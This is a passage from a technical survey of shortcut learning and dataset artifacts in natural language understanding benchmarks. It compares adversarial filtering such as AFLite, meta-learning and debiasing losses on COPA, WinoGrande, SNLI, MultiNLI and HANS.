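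The resulting training set, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 questions. Every answer is correct once and wrong once, so a model cannot infer the label from the answers alone. On samples of 100 questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 97% of the time for Balanced COPA and 100% for the original. Some of the new questions are a little tricky, such as one that depends on noticing that "a package" has become "someone's package".

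*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* reports these averages over three runs. The half-size version has as many questions as the original training set:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT-large | Balanced, half size | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT-large | Balanced, full size | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
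| RoBERTa-large | Original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, half size | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, full size | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT's results look much more like the loss of a shortcut. Its accuracy fell by nine points on the easy items and rose slightly on the hard ones, so the small overall drop does not suggest that BERT got worse at the task.

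For RoBERTa, most of the benefit seems to come from more data. With the number of questions held constant, balancing improved its accuracy on hard items by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the full set. The researchers also measured how strongly each word influenced the models' scores. After training on Balanced COPA, BERT became less sensitive to a few of the most predictive words, but RoBERTa showed no clear trend.

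### A second shortcut

Balancing the answers leaves other shortcuts in place. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, suspected that models choose whichever answer is closest in topic to the premise, without checking whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. To test this, they randomly changed which of the two each COPA test question asked for. RoBERTa-large normally scored 86.3%. Its score would have fallen to about 68% if it had paid attention to the question type, but it fell only to 82.8%.

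They then built a new test set, BCOPA-CE, in which one answer is a cause of the premise and the other is an effect. For the premise "The accident was my fault", the answers are "I felt guilty" and "I was absent-minded". The set asks for the cause in one question and the effect in another, so neither the wording of the answers nor their topic is enough. Han and Wang compared three kinds of training on it:

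| Model | Original COPA | Balanced COPA | Original COPA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| ALBERT | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

Training on Balanced COPA raised all four models' accuracy on COPA's hard subset, with RoBERTa-large improving from 83.1% to 87.0%. But all four did worse on BCOPA-CE, which targets a different shortcut. Han and Wang suggest that seeing each pair of answers twice, with a different premise each time, teaches models to rely more on topic.

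The penalty in the last column makes a model treat the two answers alike when the question type is reversed. If z₀ and z₁ are the scores that the model then gives them, the training loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_task + λ · (z₀ − z₁)², with λ = 0.01.

For example, if the original question asks for an effect, neither answer should be a good cause, so the model should not favour either. The large gains on BCOPA-CE are unsurprising because the penalty targets what that set tests. But accuracy also rose for all four models on the original test set, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and on the hard subset, by 1.1 to 2.0. These results show that training a model to avoid a shortcut does not have to lower its accuracy on the original test data. Unlike an adversarial classifier, the penalty does not push the encoder to discard information about the answers.

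Topic may not be the only pattern linking premises to answers. Kavumba and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words within each COPA answer, and RoBERTa still scored 78%. An adversarial classifier that is given only the answers is not designed to remove such a clue, because the clue depends on the premise.

### Meta-learning

The main purpose of the 2021 paper was to test meta-learning, and adversarial training served only as a comparison. Meta-learning looks for weights from which ordinary training leads to a good model, even though the training data contain artifacts. Kavumba and colleagues repeated three steps:

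1. The model takes several ordinary training steps on small batches of original questions.
2. The training program measures the resulting model's loss on a small batch of questions from a separate set, chosen to include questions that the artifacts do not solve.
3. It uses the gradient of that loss to update the weights that the model had before the first step.

For COPA, they used 450 original questions in the first step and 100 balanced ones in the second. RoBERTa-large's results from the same paper were:

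| Training | Additional data | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.5% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial classifier | None | 70.0% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Balanced COPA | 500 mirrored questions | 90.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Meta-learning | 100 balanced questions | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.8% |

Meta-learning scored highest and required far fewer handwritten questions than Balanced COPA. But its lead over Balanced COPA is two points, or ten test questions. Kavumba and colleagues did not report results for ordinary training on the same 550 questions, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the balanced examples.

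With RoBERTa-base, meta-learning scored 82.0% overall and Balanced COPA 78.2%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the easy items (87.9% versus 78.4%), while scores on the hard items are almost equal (78.4% and 78.1%). The meta-learned model may still have benefited more from the artifacts.

No balanced version of Commonsense Explanation was available, so for the second step Kavumba and colleagues used 288 hard and 288 easy items. Accuracy on the hard subset rose from 79.1% to 87.1% for RoBERTa-large and from 62.1% to 78.6% for RoBERTa-base, with small gains on the easy items. They do not state where the 288 hard items came from, and the only hard subset they describe is part of the test set. If the items came from there, the models trained on some of the questions used to evaluate them, which would inflate the gains.

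### Training on altered wording

Researchers have also tried the other kind of "adversarial training", which uses altered examples, on commonsense tasks. *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference* (2020) alters the numbers that represent the words. Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, choosing ones that made a trained RoBERTa model answer wrongly. For example, "The man craved a cigarette" became "The man craved a butt". Some replacements changed the meaning, such as "lowlife" for "skunk".

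Adding 76 altered questions to the 400 training questions raised average accuracy on the COPA test data from 85.7% to 88.2%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.1 to 2.4 points. Accuracy on questions from Balanced COPA rose by less, from 81.7% to 82.8%. Both gains were statistically significant.

This does not conflict with the losses that Kavumba and colleagues found, because the altered questions give the model more examples to learn from and nothing in the procedure removes information from its representations. Searching for replacements that fool the model may not be essential. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead added 400 questions built from web text, with wrong answers generated by the language model GPT-2, accuracy rose further, to 90.2% on COPA and 83.9% on Balanced COPA.

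## Adversarial filtering of datasets

Adversarial filtering changes the data instead of the training method. Researchers filter test sets to make a benchmark harder, and training sets to give a model fewer shortcuts to learn. The two uses are easy to confuse because filtering the test set lowers a model's score even if the model has not changed.

### Replacing the wrong answers

The first version of the method came with a multiple-choice benchmark of 113,000 questions, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) presented in *SWAG*. Each question gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings. After a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, for example, the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings come from real captions. For the wrong ones, Zellers and colleagues wanted to avoid the habits of human writers, so they had a language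 model generate 1,023 candidates per caption. They then chose among the candidates by repeating these steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, find the wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. Replace up to two per question with candidates that it scores higher.

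The classifier combined four small models that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the surviving endings and removed any that were gibberish or better than the real one. On the finished benchmark, the majority vote of five people was right 88% of the time and the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

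Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their filter considered only style. BERT soon scored over 86%. A follow-up, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), found that BERT could get 74.8% from the endings alone. To learn why the filter had failed, they ran it again with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because too few of the candidates were similar enough to human writing to be mistaken for it. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose from the candidates it is given, so the generator's quality matters as much as the classifier's strength.

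HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT-large to filter them, and adds questions from how-to articles. People score 95.6% on it, while BERT-large scored 47.3%. Part of that gap comes from the choice of filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the how-to questions with the smaller BERT-base instead, BERT-large scored 63%.

The human check was essential. After filtering, people could answer only 60% of the questions based on video captions, because many of the "wrong" endings that BERT misclassified were reasonable. Several rounds of replacing such endings and dropping confusing questions raised human accuracy to 94%, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

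Abductive NLI uses human-written answers throughout. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced this task in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. A model reads two observations, such as that Jenny left a window open and that she later found her house in a mess, and picks the more likely explanation of what happened in between. Workers wrote several plausible explanations for each pair of observations, then made each one implausible by changing a few words. The filter chose one of each kind that a model found hard to tell apart. The researchers tried two models as the filter:

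| Filter | GPT's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 88% |
| GPT | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| BERT | 63.1% | 68.6% |

Both filters made the task harder for both models, but each model did worst on the questions filtered with that model. BERT led GPT by 19 points on the questions filtered with GPT and by less than six on those filtered with BERT. Only the development and test questions were filtered, and the training set kept all the explanations. The lower scores therefore do not show what happens when a model trains on filtered data.

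### AFLite step by step

Replacing answers requires a supply of spare ones, and retraining a large model in every round is expensive. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", avoids both problems by deleting whole examples and using simple classifiers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande*. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part.
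2. Run each remaining example through the model once and store its representation, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the representations, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this for many random splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
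5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, as long as their scores reach a threshold τ.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues used 64 splits with 10,000 training examples each, a limit of k = 500 removals per round and a score threshold of τ = 0.75. The first round started with about 47,000 examples, so each example was held out in about 50 splits. If 42 of those 50 classifiers predict an example's label correctly, its score is 42 / 50 = 0.84. This is above the threshold, but the example stays in the dataset for another round if 500 others score higher. The next round's classifiers are trained without those 500 examples. If the removed examples shared a pattern with this one, perhaps only 35 of 50 new classifiers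 will label it correctly. Its score is then 0.70, which is too low for removal in that round.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind this procedure in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. For a set of examples S, let p(i) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of S predicts example i correctly when i is held out. The expected accuracy of such classifiers on held-out examples is then the average

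R(S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ p(i).

The ideal filter would find the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest R. There are too many subsets to search, so AFLite repeatedly removes the examples that contribute most to R and re-estimates the scores.

Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting examples can create new artifacts. Repeated filtering helps because AFLite's next set of classifiers can learn a new artifact and mark the examples that fit it for removal. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with one round of filtering by a single model, keeping the same number of SNLI examples in each case. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the data filtered once and 62.6% on the data filtered by AFLite.

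AFLite's main advantage over adversarial training against a hypothesis-only classifier is that it doesn't require a list of known artifacts. But it removes any example whose answer is easy to predict from RoBERTa's representation, whether that representation reflects an artifact or real understanding.

### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. The questions usually come in pairs that differ by a word or so. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "it's too small", "it" is the suitcase. By 2019, language models scored around 90% on variants of this test.

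Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write 77,000 such questions and kept the 53,000 that passed a check by three other workers. AFLite then removed questions such as a pair in which a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" or "dull". The positive word goes with the balls he loves, and the negative word with the blocks he ignores. AFLite kept a pair in which Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them has "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

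Word counts would probably miss the pattern in the monkey questions, since it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate. The researchers compared AFLite with a filter based on word counts by measuring how much the distribution of RoBERTa's representations differed between the two answers. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It fell from 2.53 to 2.42 with the word-count filter and from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite. AFLite had an advantage in this comparison because it worked directly on RoBERTa's representations.

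AFLite left 12,282 questions, including 1,767 in the test set. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set, and people scored 94.0%. Later models closed much of the gap. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the benchmark, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

RoBERTa reached 79.1% only after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had removed. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on just the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, it did no better than chance. The smaller amount of data alone doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the larger set.

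One possible explanation is that RoBERTa needs some easy examples to start learning. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found in *Dataset Cartography* that training failed when they gave RoBERTa-large less than a quarter of the WinoGrande training data, using only the questions on which its predictions varied most. Replacing a few of these with easy questions fixed the problem. The filtered training set is about 23% of the full one, so the same problem may have occurred there.

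Filtering also broke up many of the pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. The pairs were themselves a safeguard, because a model that ignores the word that changes must give the same answer to both questions and so gets one wrong.

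### SNLI before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, using representations from three different models. The table shows accuracy on the original development data and on the three filtered versions. In each case, the models trained on data filtered in the same way as the test examples:

| | Original | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
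| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa's fall from 92.6% to 62.6% is the best-known result from this work, but it compares scores on two different test sets, so it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses on the original test data when it trains on filtered data. The smaller training set accounts for only a small part of the fall, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% on the original data after training on 92,000 random examples.

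The choice of test examples could explain most of the rest. The strictest filter keeps about 17 of every 100 training examples. Suppose it keeps the same share of the test examples. A model that scores 92.6% on the original data makes 7.4 errors per 100 examples. If all of those errors are among the 17 examples that remain, the same model scores about 56% on the filtered set. The filter would probably remove some of the errors too, but the method itself still produces a very large drop.

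How RoBERTa compares with humans also depends on the filter. It scores more than four points above them on the original data, three points below on the ESIM-filtered data and 15 points below on the data filtered with RoBERTa itself.

The hypothesis-only scores are better evidence that AFLite removes artifacts. They fell by more than 23 points, although AFLite does not specifically target clues in the hypothesis. It is harder to tell how much of the artifacts remains. A score of 48.5% is well above one third, but Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions, so a model that always answered "neutral" might also score well above one third.

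On MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 90.3% before filtering and 66.2% after. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it went from 93.7% to 77.7%. (The paper's results table has the names of these two datasets the wrong way round, but its text gives the filtered scores correctly.)

### The cost on the original test data

Measuring how much accuracy is lost through filtering requires training a model on filtered data and testing it on unfiltered data. Le Bras and colleagues do not report this test for SNLI. The closest evidence comes from Swayamdipta and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of several datasets.

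They chose most of these subsets by watching how a model's predictions changed during training. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability the model gave to each example's correct label. The mean of these probabilities is the model's confidence on that example, and their standard deviation is its variability. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.58 and a variability of 0.29. They called examples with low confidence "hard to learn" and those with high variability "ambiguous". For WinoGrande, they also tried the one third of the examples that AFLite would keep.

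| Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 90.2% | 79.7% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 89.8% | 73.3% |
| AFLite third | – | – | 76.8% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8% | 89.5% | 77.9% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2% | 90.1% | 78.7% |

On the two NLI datasets, training only on the hard third lowered accuracy by less than one point, and training on the ambiguous third lowered it by almost nothing. These are the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Still, the loss is clearly far below 30 points, and it is similar to or smaller than the loss from adversarial classifiers on SNLI, which was 0.7 to 2.9 points with a single classifier.

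The only figure for AFLite itself comes from WinoGrande. Training on the third of the data that AFLite kept gave accuracy 2.9 points lower than training on the full set, but 3.5 points higher than training on a random third. The test questions had also been filtered with AFLite, so even this figure does not measure accuracy on unfiltered data. On SNLI, the drop in accuracy could also be larger with AFLite's strictest setting, which keeps a sixth of the data instead of a third.

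### Accuracy on new data

To test transfer, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa-large on these, on all of SNLI, and on a random 182,000 examples. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Test set | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
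| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The three HANS categories differ in how the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In the first, the words can appear in any order. In the second, they form an unbroken string from the premise, as in the premise "The lawyer by the judge smiled" and the hypothesis "The judge smiled". In the third, they form a complete phrase or clause of the premise, as in the premise "If the judge smiled, the lawyer left" and the hypothesis "The judge smiled".

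Filtering improved accuracy in all three HANS categories. The smaller training set does not explain the gains, because training on the random subset lowered HANS scores. The gain on subsequences is much larger than the differences between runs, but the gain on constituents is less certain because the filtered model's scores there had a standard deviation of 15 points.

However, Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS examples labelled "not entailed". A model that never predicted "entailment" would get 100% on these, so any change that makes a model predict "entailment" less often raises its score. Filtering may have caused such a change, since it left an unusually large share of neutral examples in the training data, and "neutral" counts as "not entailed" on HANS. Accuracy on the entailed half of HANS would show whether the model had got better at distinguishing the two cases. Without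 it, the gains could reflect better reasoning, a shift towards "neutral", or both.

Outside HANS, filtering made little difference. Compared with training on all of SNLI, it gained about one point on the diagnostic examples about logic, on those about word meaning, and on the "competence" stress test. It lost 2.7 points on the diagnostic examples about who did what to whom, and 1.5 on a stress test that adds irrelevant text. It gained two points on examples requiring world knowledge, but the random subset gained more.

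Le Bras and colleagues also used Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote so that a model would get them wrong but another person would get them right (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019). The examples were collected in three rounds, with stronger target models in the later ones. Le Bras and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on SNLI, then trained it further on the examples from each round. Starting from filtered SNLI instead of the full dataset raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in round one, from 48.3% to 49.1% in round two and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round three. The first gain is sizeable, but they did not average over several runs or compare the filtered data with a random subset.

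Experiments by Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that ambiguous examples are better to keep than the hardest ones. On the diagnostic examples, RoBERTa scored 61.8% after training on all of SNLI, 62.0% after training on the hard-to-learn third and 63.5% after training on the ambiguous third. On the original Winograd questions, training on all of WinoGrande gave 86.0%, the third selected by AFLite gave 86.6% and the ambiguous third gave 87.6%. The 0.6-point difference between the full set and AFLite's third amounts to fewer than two of the test's 273 questions.

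### Easy examples and wrong labels

One objection to filtering is that it removes examples that are easy even without artifacts. AFLite deleted an SNLI pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove examples that are simply easy, and suggest that future filters consider human accuracy before and after filtering.

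Filtered datasets, like other hard subsets, tend to collect mislabelled examples. AFLite, for instance, kept a pair with a premise describing an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". The pair is labelled "neutral", though many readers would say "entailment". Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise found that many hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. In one WinoGrande question, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them was careless. The answer should be Cynthia, but the official answer is Amy.

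In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared 18 filter models. They changed AFLite to train its linear classifiers only on training examples, then filtered the validation examples separately. In SNLI and MultiNLI, five people had labelled each validation example, and they agreed less about the examples that remained when the filter model was stronger. Agreement was consistently high on the examples removed in the first round.

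Low agreement does not always mean that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues point out that people may genuinely disagree about what a sentence implies, and that such examples can be useful if a model has to predict how the answers are distributed. But benchmarks usually count only the majority label as correct, so much of the difference between two models' scores on a filtered test set may come from questions that people dispute.

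### Fairness to the model used as the filter

A filtered test set can also be unfair to some models. Phang and colleagues ranked 18 models on the full validation data, then ranked them again on data filtered with each model in turn. No model rose in the ranking when the data was filtered with that same model, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which were already near the bottom. This confirms on a larger scale what the abductive NLI results had suggested.

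The order of the other models changed as well. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation data, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. When 18 models score within about ten points of each other, just above chance, a few lucky answers can move a model up or down several places. On the two commonsense datasets that Phang and colleagues tested, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order depended on the filter.

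There are reasonable replies to this objection. The filtered data were harder for almost every model, not just the filter, and one would expect some instability in the ranking when only difficult questions remain. BERT-large was also still the best model on HellaSwag, even though it was the filter. Phang and colleagues do not reject the method, but they recommend testing many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it. Filtering with several models at once might make the rankings fairer, but they expect it would still favour examples with low agreement.

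*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) is more critical of filtering. It accepts the concerns behind the practice but argues that researchers can address them directly with better ordinary test sets. Its criteria for a good benchmark include covering the full range of relevant language, having consistent labels, and being large enough to detect real differences between models. Filtering can work against all three because it removes examples the filter model already handles well, keeps those with disputed labels, and shrinks the test set.

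This objection applies mainly to test sets. A training set does not have to rank models fairly or represent the whole task, as long as models trained on it do better on new data.

### Artifacts that survive the filter

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) also object to filtering training data. They argue that no filter removes every artifact, and that a model may still rely on the remaining ones, which are harder to find. To test a model's robustness, they propose instead training it mostly on examples where shortcuts work and testing it on examples where they fail.

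One way Reif and Schwartz find examples of the second kind is to group similar examples by their representations and pick out those whose label differs from the most common one in their group. RoBERTa-large trained on all of MultiNLI scored 71.9% on such test examples. When they removed the corresponding examples from the training data, about a fifth of the total, its score fell to 50.5%. On the HANS examples that are not entailed, its score fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

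They then kept only the most ambiguous third of this reduced training set, using Swayamdipta and colleagues' measure. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 51.4%. On a dataset of duplicate questions, the same procedure raised it from 31.3% to 32.5%. A debiasing method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut can solve did no better.

Reif and Schwartz had first removed the counterexamples that a filter would normally keep, so these small gains do not show that filtering fails on ordinary datasets. When they put back 20% of the missing counterexamples, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy. These results suggest that filtering works, when it does, by removing easy examples so that the counterexamples have more influence, but it cannot supply counterexamples that nobody collected.

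## Reweighting and ensemble methods compared

Reweighting and ensemble methods change how much a model learns from each training example, whereas adversarial classifiers change its representations and filters change its data. If reweighting and ensemble methods also lower accuracy on the original test data, the drop probably comes from training against a shortcut, whichever method is used.

Each method starts with a shortcut-only model, a weak classifier that sees only the features researchers distrust. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used features such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis appears there as an unbroken string. The shortcut-only model's predictions guide the main model's training but are not used at test time.

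### How each method treats a biased example

Two training pairs might share the hypothesis "The lawyer smiled". The premise "The judge and the lawyer smiled" entails it, while "The judge said the lawyer smiled" neither entails nor contradicts it. Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so the shortcut-only model might give both pairs an 80% probability of entailment and 10% for each other label. Partway through training, the main model might give both pairs 60% for entailment, 30% for neutral and 10% for contradiction.

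Let p be the main model's probabilities, b the shortcut-only model's, and y the correct label. Reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by one minus the shortcut-only model's probability for the correct label:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y.

The entailed pair gets a weight of 0.2 and the neutral pair 0.9. Debiased focal loss, a variant from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises each weight to a power γ. With their usual γ = 2, the weights become 0.04 and 0.81.

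Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label k, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the loss from the result:

q_k = p_k b_k / Σ p_j b_j, L = −log q_y.

For both pairs, the combined probability of entailment is 0.48 / 0.52 = 92%, so the loss is close to zero for the entailed pair and large for the neutral pair. Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the shortcut features and the rest of the example are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues think this assumption is often too strong, so they also tried "learned mixing", in which the main model sets the weight of the shortcut-only model on each example. Because the main model can learn to set that weight to zero, they added a penalty to discourage this.

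Confidence regularisation comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and then train the main model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities t in a flattened form:

s_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ t_j^(1 − b_y), L = −Σ s_k · log p_k.

If the teacher gives the correct label 90% and each of the others 5%, the target for the entailed pair is 47% for entailment and about 26% for each other label. For the neutral pair, the target for the correct label drops only to 87%.

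The table shows how strongly one training step would push up the main model's score for the correct label. In ordinary training, this equals one minus the probability the model already gives that label.

| Method | Entailed pair | Neutral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Reweighting | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.13 | 0.57 |

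Reweighting and product of experts both cut the influence of the entailed pair to a fifth. Product of experts also increases the influence of the neutral pair, because the main model has to outweigh the 80% probability that the shortcut-only model assigns to entailment. Confidence regularisation lowers the main model's confidence in entailment from 60% towards 47%, but entailment remains the most likely label, so the model can still classify the pair correctly.

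### Accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS

Four papers tested these methods on BERT-base trained on MultiNLI. One of them, *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), arrived independently at the product-of-experts loss. In the table, HANS accuracy covers both the entailed and the non-entailed examples, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

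| Source | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary training | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| | Learned mixing | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| | Learned mixing with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| | Product of experts | 81.7% | 68.7% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 4 runs | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.9 ± 1.9% |
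| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3 ± 0.6% |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.8% | 72.0 ± 1.4% |
| Utama and colleagues, 5 runs | Ordinary training | 84.3 ± 0.3% | 61.1 ± 1.1% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% (test set) | 69.2 ± 2.6% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.3 ± 0.1% | 69.1 ± 1.2% |

The MultiNLI scores are from the matched development set, except for the one marked "test set", where ordinary training scored 84.6%. He et al. report F1 scores for each HANS label instead of accuracy, but the two scores determine the accuracy. For each label, F1 / (2 − 2·F1) equals the number of correct answers for that label divided by the total number of errors across both labels. If r₁ and r₂ are these ratios, accuracy is (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + r₁ + r₂). The table shows the average over the three HANS categories.

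Reweighting lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 0.7 points and product of experts lowered it by 0.3 to 2.8 points, but both improved accuracy on HANS by several points. A single adversarial classifier caused losses of similar size on SNLI, though the datasets and base models differ.

Small differences between the methods mean little. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs on HANS but gave no figures for it, and the product-of-experts scores in the table range from 66.3% to 69.2%. The 17-point gain in He and colleagues' experiment looks exceptional mainly because their ordinary model scored about ten points lower than the other ordinary models.

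The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the base model. When He and colleagues trained three models against the same hand-built features, BERT lost 2.8 points on MultiNLI, ESIM lost 9.2, and a simpler model that ignores word order lost 13.4. When they trained against a hypothesis-only model instead, the losses were 0.2, 3.1 and 3.6 points. On SNLI, product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.4 points, far less than it lowered InferSent's.

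He and colleagues also tried deleting every training example that the shortcut-only model got right. When that model used the hand-built features, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 51.7%. On HANS, BERT predicted "not entailed" for almost every example and scored about 51%. Deletion had created the opposite shortcut, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned it might. With product of experts, F1 rose for both labels in all three HANS categories, so the improvement was more than a general shift towards "not entailed".

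### Settings chosen on the challenge set

Some of the scores in the table come from methods tuned on HANS. HANS has no separate development set, and Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty in learned mixing by testing on HANS, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fixed γ at 2 for their main result, then tried five values on HANS for a fairer comparison with Clark and colleagues. The best value, γ = 3, raised HANS accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.2 points. Many of the differences between methods are no larger than that gain on HANS.

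Confidence regularisation has no strength setting to choose, so its result is easier to trust. But all the known-shortcut methods had some advantage on HANS, because the researchers designed the overlap features with it in mind.

### Whether the cost comes from discarded training signal

According to Utama et al., reweighting and product of experts lose accuracy on MultiNLI because they let the model learn little from examples that a shortcut solves, even though those examples also teach the task. He et al. had already suggested this, and also noted that these methods do not aim for the highest accuracy on data resembling the training set. If the first reason is the main one, a method that keeps using every example should avoid the loss in accuracy.

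The MultiNLI result supports this. Confidence regularisation gained eight points on HANS, about as much as product of experts, with no loss of accuracy on MultiNLI. Most of the gain came from two of the three HANS categories, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% and from 57.9% to 67.2%. In the third, where the shared words can appear in any order, it rose by less than a point.

But about three of the eight points gained on HANS came from training on a teacher's probabilities, a general form of regularisation that does not target any shortcut. When Utama and colleagues left out the shortcut-specific step of flattening those probabilities, BERT's accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%.

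A further check by Utama and colleagues could support either explanation. When they added the shortcut-only model's predictions back to the product-of-experts model at test time, MultiNLI accuracy returned to normal and HANS accuracy dropped again. A model that had fully learned the task and lacked only the shortcut would behave the same way.

Other datasets show more of a trade-off. With a hypothesis-only shortcut model, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on hard MultiNLI examples from 76.8% to 78.3% without lowering development accuracy. Product of experts raised it further, to 79.8%, but lowered development accuracy by 0.8 points.

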